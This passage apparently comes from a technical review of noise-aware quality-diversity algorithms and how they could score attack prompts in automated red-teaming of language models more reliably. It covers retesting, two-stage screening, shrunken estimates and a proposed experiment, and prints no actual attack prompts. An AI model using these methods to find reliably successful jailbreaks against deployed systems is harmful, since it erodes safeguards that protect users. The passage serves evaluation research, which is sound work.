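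On the walker, ARIA's score depended on its starting point. It scored 81 when it started from an archive built by plain MAP-Elites, compared with 186 for fixed sampling with the reward for consistency. It scored 248 when it started from a single controller that another method had already optimised for average performance.

ARIA uses 4,096 evaluations per step for 100 steps, or about 410,000 for each cell, and the runs on the arm and the ant had a total budget of 428 million. The competing algorithms had the same budget, so ARIA's advantage on the arm came from how it used the evaluations. Few applications could run so many, and later comparisons left ARIA out for this reason.

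### Reserving a quarter of the budget for retests

Archive-sampling cannot run when the archive is larger than the evaluation budget for one generation. Extract-MAP-Elites, which Flageat and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using 25% of each generation's evaluations for retests, whatever the size of the archive. It uses a depth of 8.

With 1,024 evaluations per generation, the program takes 256 solutions out of the archive for retesting. It chooses them at random, but the chance of being picked falls steeply with a solution's rank in its cell, so most retests go to elites and close runners-up. The solutions below them move up to fill the gaps. The other 768 evaluations go to newcomers. (The paper's worked example gives each newcomer one evaluation, while its list of settings gives two.)

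The program keeps a record of every evaluation of each solution. After a retest, it adds the new result to the record, re-estimates the solution's fitness and descriptor, and returns the solution to the archive under the same rule it applies to new solutions. If the new descriptor places the solution in another cell, the solution competes there, so the program needs no separate rule for solutions that move between cells.

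Each elite is retested much less often than in Archive-sampling. If all 256 retests in a generation went to the elites of a full 1,024-cell archive, each elite would be retested about once every four generations. An elite that scored well by luck can therefore stay in the archive for a while and produce offspring. The method rests on the assumption that errors lasting this long do little harm.

| Method | Evaluations for each newcomer | Retests of stored solutions | Depth |
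|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | None | 1 |
| Fixed sampling | Usually 30 to 50 in these comparisons | None | 1 |
| Adaptive sampling | From 1 up to the number the elite has had | The elite, when a challenger fails | 8 or 10 |
| Deep-Grid | 1 | None | 32 or 50 |
| Archive-sampling | 1 or 2 | Every solution in every generation | 2 |
| Parallel-Adaptive-sampling | The median number for stored solutions | Every solution in every generation | 2 |
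| Extract-MAP-Elites | 1 or 2 | 25% of the evaluations in each generation | 8 |

The 2025 experiment used 1,024 evaluations per generation and ten runs per method. The tasks were the six-legged robot, the walker, the ant, and two versions of the arm, one with noisy fitness and one with noisy descriptors. Extract-MAP-Elites matched or beat the best competitor on every task, and on the ant it beat all the competitors tested.

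The other methods each had a weakness. Plain MAP-Elites was among the worst throughout. Fixed sampling did well when only the descriptors were noisy but poorly on the ant. Deep-Grid did poorly when the descriptor noise was large compared with the cells. Adaptive sampling worked on the arm but did poorly on the harder tasks, where it used much of its budget on retests and explored too little. It also took several orders of magnitude longer to run than the others.

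Extract-MAP-Elites' win on the ant is less conclusive because the comparison there left out Archive-sampling, one of the two best methods on that task in 2023. Retesting the full archive would have needed 2,048 evaluations per generation, twice the budget. The experiment also left out Parallel-Adaptive-sampling on every task. The results support Extract-MAP-Elites when evaluations are scarce compared with the size of the archive, but they don't show which method is better on the ant when there are enough evaluations to retest everything.

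Archive-sampling could run on the walker and the arm with noisy descriptors, and it was one of the best methods there. Extract-MAP-Elites still gave its final elites significantly more evaluations than Archive-sampling did. It concentrated its retests near the top of each cell, whereas Archive-sampling divides them equally between the elite and the runner-up.

A second experiment added the same features to an established algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to improve robot controllers. Both versions had 128 evaluations per generation. The original used them all on newcomers, while the modified version used 96 on newcomers and 32 on retests. The modified version ended with a higher corrected QD-Score on all three tasks, but it also stored more solutions per cell, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the retests.

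There is little independent evidence. Flageat and Cully took part in all the comparisons from 2020 onwards described here, helped design most of the competing methods, and used much the same few tasks each time. As of late 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the 2025 results and no newer noise-aware method of this kind. The closest outside support comes from a different kind of search, in which Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that coordinate language models (*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*). They tested most candidates lightly and the finalists fully, and matched or slightly exceeded the average results of full testing with about half as many evaluations.

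## Whether these methods carry over to language-model targets

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have run a noise-aware quality-diversity algorithm on attack prompts and reported a corrected archive. New attack searches still tend to score each prompt on one response. For example, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a budget of 1,000 evaluations, each of which scores one prompt-response pair. The case for using the robotics methods on language models therefore depends on a few related experiments and on whether the methods' assumptions hold for attack prompts.

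### The nearest experiments

The closest match, from text generation, is *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which used quality-diversity search to make a model write varied programs and stories. The method evolves numerical inputs that steer the model. Borrowing from the noise-aware robotics work, it stores three evaluations for each archive entry, compares entries by the median of the three, and re-evaluates 10% of the elites in every generation.

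On a set of programming problems, the method reached a QD-Score of 26.3, against 19.8 for the best competitor and 13.8 for plain MAP-Elites. This doesn't show that the repeated evaluations helped, because the method differs from its competitors in several other ways. Guo and colleagues tested some of the method's features by removing them one at a time, but never removed the repeated evaluations. They also don't report a corrected archive.

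It isn't clear how much repetition took place. The reported total for a run of 500 evaluations is 590 model calls. Generating three texts for each of 500 candidates would take 1,500 calls, and one mutation method, used 35% of the time, needs nine calls by itself. Perhaps the program mostly rescored stored texts instead of generating new ones. Rescoring stored code would give the same result every time.

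With yes-or-no scores, the median of three is a majority vote. In the running example, where 90% of candidate prompts work 5% of the time and 10% work 60%, a majority vote would cut the share of weak prompts among first winners from 43% to 9%. But every winner would still score 1, so a prompt that works every time could not replace one that works 60% of the time.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for arrangements of objects, lights and cameras that make a robot-control model fail. They tried each arrangement four times and scored it by the share of failures. But if the model failed all four times, they scored the arrangement 0, because they wanted to train the model on its own occasional successes. This rule adds another error, because an arrangement that makes the model fail 90% of the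 time scores 0 about two times in three.

With so few possible scores, ties were common, and comparing each new arrangement with the best in its cell gave the search little guidance. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each cell a threshold that moves only a tenth of the way towards any higher score. This reduces the effect of one lucky result, but the threshold never falls and the search never retests an arrangement. If an attack search used the same rule with one response per prompt, 320 prompts that each work 5% of the time would produce about 16 successes and raise the threshold to 0.81.

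Systems that search for computer programs also must choose between testing more candidates and measuring each one better, and several evaluate in stages. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved algorithms for training simulated robots and game players. The results of such algorithms can depend heavily on the random seed, and one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on the same task with three seeds. The system trains every candidate briefly with one seed, promising ones four times as long with two seeds, and five finalists twenty times as long with three. In the runs they measured, this took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for testing all 230 candidates fully.

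Much of that saving comes from shorter training, which has no close equivalent in an attack search. Staging also doesn't remove the winner's curse if the last stage is used both to pick the winner and to produce the published score, as it is here. The program with the three very different results has a reported average of 965, or 141 times the baseline, and one seed accounts for nearly all of that average.

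Other staged systems use their stages to catch broken programs or correct a biased proxy, not to repeat a random trial and see whether the result holds. *CUCo* (2026), which searches for faster programs and keeps a MAP-Elites archive, scores a candidate zero if it fails either of the first two of three levels. *BiFE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened rules for an optimisation solver with a proxy that takes little computation, then ran the solver only on the most promising ones.

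### Whether repeated responses are independent

Retesting assumes that every response to a prompt is an independent draw from the same distribution. This is nearly true of an open model run on the tester's own hardware, with fixed weights and new random numbers for each call. It is less certain for a hosted model, because the provider may update the model, and a cache may return an old response when the same prompt is sent again.

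If the target returns a stored response when a prompt is repeated, retesting can't show whether an attack is reliable, because a prompt that succeeded once by luck would succeed every time. A tester can check for this by sending the same harmless request for a long story several times at temperature 1. Identical stories would be a clear sign that responses are being stored.

After a provider updates the target model, old results can keep distorting an elite's score. Suppose an elite has produced 60 unsafe responses in 100, and then stronger safeguards cut its success rate to 20%. After 20 more responses its average is still about 53%, so it keeps its place over a newcomer that succeeds 40% of the time on the new version. Extract-MAP-Elites could have this problem because it keeps every past result of a solution. The simplest remedy is to request a fixed version of the model where the provider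 offers one, and to discard old counts when the version changes. Alternating calls between the elite and the newcomer also helps, because both are then tested under the same conditions.

Even weak dependence between responses makes them less informative. If any two responses to a prompt have correlation *ρ*, then *n* responses contain as much information about its success rate as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

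independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.1, 50 responses are worth only 8.5. If the tester suspects that conditions vary from hour to hour, it is better to spread the responses over several days than to collect them all at once.

### What extra responses cost

Attack searches use far fewer evaluations per cell than most of the robot experiments. In the 2023 comparison by Flageat and Cully, even the smallest budget was about 750 evaluations per cell. Mitra's search over attack strategies used about four, and Mitra's later study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), used about 35.

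| Search | Evaluations per run | Cells | Evaluations per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, largest budget | 49 million | 1,024 | 48,000 |
| Robots, smallest budget | 768,000 | 1,024 | 750 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 24,000 to 49,000 | 100 | 240 to 490 |
| Mitra, Gemma models | 10,000 | 288 | 35 |
| Mitra, attack strategies | about 900 | 216 | 4 |

A search on the scale of Rainbow Teaming is therefore comparable to the low end of the robot experiments. Retesting every stored solution in every generation would be impractical for the smaller searches, and even selective retesting would be very limited at four evaluations per cell.

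However, a retest can take much less compute than a new prompt. It involves no rewriting, only one call to the target and one to a judge that scores the response. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters and all calls are equally long, a retest with Rainbow Teaming's models and an 8-billion-parameter target takes 78 units of compute (one per billion parameters), against 428 for the seven calls that a new prompt takes. Adding 16,000 retests to a search with 64,000 new prompts would increase the compute by only about 5%. With a large hosted target and a small judge, target calls use most of the compute, and a retest may take almost as much as a new prompt.

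Mitra reports that each search took about four hours and that replaying a finished archive on another model took about eight minutes, so ten replays would take about a third as long as a search. Mitra replayed archives only on other models and at temperature 0, so the replays don't show how reliable the attacks were against their original targets. Testing that should take a similar amount of time per replay.

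Some developers already collect repeated responses when red-teaming outside archive searches. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports red-teaming with several responses per prompt because a single response would obscure whether the model is vulnerable to a borderline prompt.

### Whether similar prompts have similar success rates

Deep-Grid uses the scores of a solution's near relatives instead of retesting the solution, so it depends on those relatives performing similarly. The evidence from language models is mostly against this. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, though they studied plain requests, not attacks. Shelar and Desell, who group prompts by their text, caution that a measured difference in text does not show that two prompts produce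 different behaviour.

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped how three models' responses vary with two features of a prompt's framing. They ran MAP-Elites with 15,000 prompts per model on a grid of 625 cells. For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that similar prompts are similarly successful. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of the 227 filled cells scored above 0.5, but they were mixed with safe cells, and small changes to a prompt could switch the model between high and low scores. No cell scored above 0.5 for GPT-5-Mini.

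Chance could explain part of both patterns. The targets ran at temperature 0.7, and the algorithm kept the best score in each cell. Each filled cell in the Llama map received about 38 prompts on average, so a plateau of high scores could appear even if most prompts usually failed. In the GPT-OSS map, two neighbouring cells might differ only because one had a lucky response. Munshi and colleagues would need to send the same prompts again to tell how much of each pattern is due to chance.

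If success rates vary within a family of similar prompts, averaging over relatives has limited value. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25. Testing a thousand relatives would measure the family's average precisely, but using that average to estimate any one member's success rate would still give a typical error of about 0.25. Four responses to the prompt itself would be as precise if its success rate is near one half.

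Deep-Grid has a second difficulty with searches like Rainbow Teaming because it relies on offspring landing in their parent's cell. Rainbow Teaming rewrites each parent to fit a chosen cell, so most offspring land elsewhere. ARIA has an even more basic problem, since it gradually adjusts lists of numbers and a prompt is not a list of numbers. Methods that retest the prompt itself don't have to assume anything about related prompts.

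### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many of the robot results use continuous scores, often with Gaussian noise. When outcomes are yes or no, an attack that succeeds on its first try has an average score of 1, so it beats any elite whose average is below 1, however many times that elite has been tested. The closest equivalent among the robot tasks is a walker that sometimes falls.

Extract-MAP-Elites could probably cope with this. A search with 2,000 iterations and batches of 32, the larger of Rainbow Teaming's two stated batch sizes, gets 64,000 responses, ignoring the similarity filter. Reserving 25% of them for retests leaves 160 retests and 480 new prompts for each of 100 cells. In the running example, about 50 of those 480 prompts succeed on their first response and go to the top of the cell, so there are about three retests for each. A weak prompt usually fails its first retest, which lowers its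 average to 0.5, below that of a typical strong elite. But when the search stops, some cells will be topped by a newcomer that succeeded once and was never retested.

Adaptive sampling would use its budget less efficiently. It retests the elite each time a newcomer falls short, and about 90% of newcomers in the running example fail on their first response. Once the cells have strong elites, nearly half of all responses would go to remeasuring elites that the program has already measured well.

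Ties also remain common after several responses. Suppose a program sends the elite and a newcomer four times each and replaces the elite only if the newcomer has more successes. A newcomer that works 90% of the time fails to replace an elite that works 60% of the time in about 27% of such comparisons, and three quarters of those failures are ties. Sending both prompts a few more times after a tie is better than automatically keeping the elite.

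The noise also depends on the success rate, with a variance of 0.24 for a prompt that works 60% of the time and 0.05 for one that works 5% of the time. Giving more retests to the prompts with the most variable results therefore makes sense when comparing two well-tested prompts. But this rule would neglect a prompt with one success in one attempt, which has shown no variation and most needs another test.

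### Screening prompts before they enter the archive

A program could send every candidate prompt four times and admit it only if at least three responses are unsafe, instead of admitting it after one unsafe response. A weak prompt passes this test with probability 0.0005 and a strong one with probability 0.475. Since there are nine weak candidates for every strong one, weak prompts make up 0.9% of those admitted, compared with 43% under ordinary scoring. The test requires four responses per candidate, and most of these go to prompts that fail immediately.

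Two-stage screening requires fewer responses. The program sends each candidate prompt once and rejects it if the response is safe. Otherwise, it sends the prompt three more times and admits it if at least two of the new responses are unsafe. A weak prompt passes both stages with probability 0.05 × 0.00725 = 0.00036, and a strong one with probability 0.6 × 0.648 = 0.39. Weak prompts then make up 0.8% of those admitted. Only 10.5% of candidates reach the second stage, so the program uses an average of 1 + 3 × 0.105, or about 1.3, responses per candidate.

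The table compares the three rules for an archive of 100 cells with 320 responses per cell, assuming the first prompt admitted to a cell is never replaced. The last two columns give the expected sum of the elites' true success rates when 10% of candidates are strong, as in the running example, and when 1% are.

| Rule for admission | Strong prompts admitted | Weak share of elites (10% strong) | True QD-Score (10% strong) | True QD-Score (1% strong) |
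|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 60% | 43% | 36 | 11 |
| 3 successes in 4 | 48% | 0.9% | 58 | 19 |
| One success, then 2 in 3 | 39% | 0.8% | 60 | 38 |

Two-stage screening rejects more strong prompts than the other rules, but it can test about three times as many candidates as the rule that requires three successes in four. Testing more candidates matters most when strong prompts are rare. In the last column, two-stage screening leaves about 31% of cells empty, compared with about 66% for the three-in-four rule.

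If every candidate attack on a well-defended target works 1% of the time, two-stage screening will probably leave the whole archive empty, whereas ordinary scoring would fill about 96 cells with apparently perfect attacks. The empty archive is less misleading, but a developer could take it to mean that the target never fails. The program should therefore also report the share of unsafe responses among all first responses, which selection does not affect and which would be about 1% here.

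Some evidence suggests that the benefits of confirmation may be limited. Hu and Tang tested a rule that chose the best rewrite of a model's instructions on half of the selection questions, then accepted it only if it also did better than the current instructions on the other half. With 16 questions, complete runs using this rule ended 1.6 percentage points below runs that accepted the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. A conventional significance test did clearly worse on one task, lowering the result by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another.

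Their setting suited confirmation less well than an attack search would. Each half had only eight questions, and the program reused them in every generation, so the confirming data were not really fresh. An attack search can draw new responses whenever it needs them. Still, the result shows that a rule can improve individual decisions without improving the whole run.

A program could also choose the number of trials according to how clear the difference in results is. *PACE* (2026) describes such a test for agents that modify themselves, in which the old and new versions attempt the same tasks. In the version that Hu and Tang tried, the test bets half of an imaginary stake on each task where the results differ and accepts the new version once the stake has grown by a factor of 1/*α*, where *α* is the tolerated error rate. With *α* = 0.05, the new version needs at least eight wins, which is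 a lot to require for one cell of an archive. The error rate also applies to each decision separately, so if 40,000 newcomers were no better than the elites they challenged, up to 2,000 could still replace them.

### Ranking prompts by their counts

After screening, a program still has to compare prompts that it has tested different numbers of times. Suppose a prompt has produced *s* unsafe responses in *n* attempts. Its *mean* is *s*/*n*. A *lower confidence bound* is a cautious estimate that the true rate probably exceeds; the exact one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* at which *s* or more successes in *n* attempts would have a probability of 5%. A *shrunken estimate* pulls the mean towards the average for all candidates, and pulls harder when *n* is small. If success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*, it is

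(*α* + *s*) ÷ (*α* + *β* + *n*).

The running example has an average success rate of 0.105 and a reliability of 0.29. A beta distribution with the same mean and reliability has *α* = 0.26 and *β* = 2.19.

| Unsafe responses | Mean | Lower 95% bound | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 5 of 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
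| 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The mean ranks the least-tested prompt first, with 1 success in 1 trial. The other two rules more sensibly rank it third and put the prompt with 12 successes in 20 first. For attacks that seldom succeed, the lower bound can fall far below the observed rate. It scores a prompt with 5 successes in 100 at less than half its observed rate, and would score one with 1 success in 20 at 0.003. Adding up lower bounds would therefore understate the QD-Score, and the total would rise with more testing even if the attacks stayed the same. The shrunken estimate keeps rare attacks near their observed rates when they are well tested.

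A lower bound doesn't fully protect against luck either. In a cell where nothing works more than 5% of the time, a new prompt with one success in one attempt has a bound of 0.05 and ranks above a prompt with 5 successes in 100. The newer prompt would still rank higher after one failed retest. The shrunken estimate also puts the newer prompt first, but for a better reason, because a prompt that has succeeded once in the running example has a 57% chance of being strong.

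That reasoning would be wrong for a better-defended target, so the program has to fit *α* and *β* to the target it is attacking. If every candidate worked 1% of the time, a correctly fitted estimate would stay at 0.01 even after a success. One response per prompt isn't enough to fit *α* and *β*, because the overall share of successes is the same whether all prompts work 10% of the time or a tenth of them always work. The program needs second responses to some prompts, including a random sample of those that failed the first time.

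The beta distribution may also fit badly. In the running example, a prompt with three successes in four attempts is almost certainly strong, and its expected success rate is 0.59, but the beta distribution gives 0.50. Hu and Tang found that shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 percentage points in particular settings. Shrunken estimates are therefore useful for choosing between prompts during a search, but published success rates should come from fresh responses.

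None of these rules will keep an attack that rarely succeeds when one that succeeds more often competes for the same cell. A developer who cares about rare but severe responses needs to store the attacks that produce them separately, for example by keeping a second prompt in each cell for the most severe grade.

### A scoring procedure

The following procedure combines two-stage screening with the selective retests of Extract-MAP-Elites. It assumes that each outcome is yes or no and that each prompt is assigned to a cell in advance.

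1. The developer fixes the target's version, system prompt and decoding settings, and checks that repeated calls produce new responses.
2. The program sends each new prompt once. After an unsafe response, it keeps sending the prompt until it has two more unsafe responses, which admit the prompt, or two safe ones, which do not.
3. The program stores both counts, *s* and *n*, for up to eight prompts per cell. Prompts that fail the screening can stay as parents but can't become elites.
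4. Admitted prompts compete on their shrunken estimates. When two are close, the program sends both again before it replaces the elite.
5. The program regularly retests elites and their closest rivals, adding every result to the counts.
6. When the search ends, the program freezes the archive and sends each elite 50 more times. The developer publishes success rates from these responses only, after people have checked a random sample of the judge's verdicts.

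The final check takes 5,000 of the 64,000 responses, or about 8%. Its standard error is about 0.07 for a single elite with a success rate of 0.6, and about 0.7 for the QD-Score of 100 such elites. If a quarter of the remaining 59,000 responses are repeats, that gives about 15,000 repeats and leaves 44,000 responses for new prompts. In the running example, stopping the second stage early reduces it to 2.3 responses on average, so screening uses nearly 11,000 of the repeats. That leaves about 4,000, or 40 per cell, for retesting elites and fitting the beta distribution. About 500 second responses to randomly chosen prompts that failed the first time should be enough for the fitting, since the program retests all the successes anyway.

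### An experiment at equal budget

A direct test would run four versions of the same attack search on an open model, with the same rewriting model, judge, starting prompts and grid:

- ordinary MAP-Elites with one response per prompt
- fixed sampling with four responses per prompt
- Extract-MAP-Elites with 25% of responses for retests, ranking by the mean
- the procedure above.

Each version would get 59,000 target responses for its search, including all screening and retests. The researchers would then send every final elite from each version to the target 50 more times. The main outcome would be the corrected QD-Score, reported alongside the recorded score and the number of filled cells. Since retests skip the rewriting step, the researchers should also compare the versions at equal total compute.

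The experiment needs many runs. In Mitra's study of Gemma models, the standard deviation of the success rate between runs ranged from 1.3 to 10.6 percentage points. With three runs per model, no difference could have reached the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided permutation test. If the corrected QD-Score, which is out of 100, had a standard deviation of 10 between runs, ten runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. In the running example, the expected difference between ordinary scoring and two-stage screening is 24 points.

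Real attack prompts may be more reliable than those in the running example, so the researchers should first estimate the reliability, *R*, by sending each of about 1,000 randomly chosen candidates twice. If weak prompts worked 1% of the time and strong ones 99%, ordinary scoring would produce a true QD-Score of about 91 out of 100, and the other versions could improve on it only a little. The researchers should also include a well-defended target, where strong prompts are rarer and the methods will probably differ most.

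A smaller test would show whether Deep-Grid is worth including in the comparison. The researchers could take 20 elites, have the rewriting model produce ten close variants of each, and send every variant to the target 50 times, for 10,000 responses in total. If success rates varied much less among variants of the same elite than between variants of different elites, testing an elite's variants could replace some of its retests.
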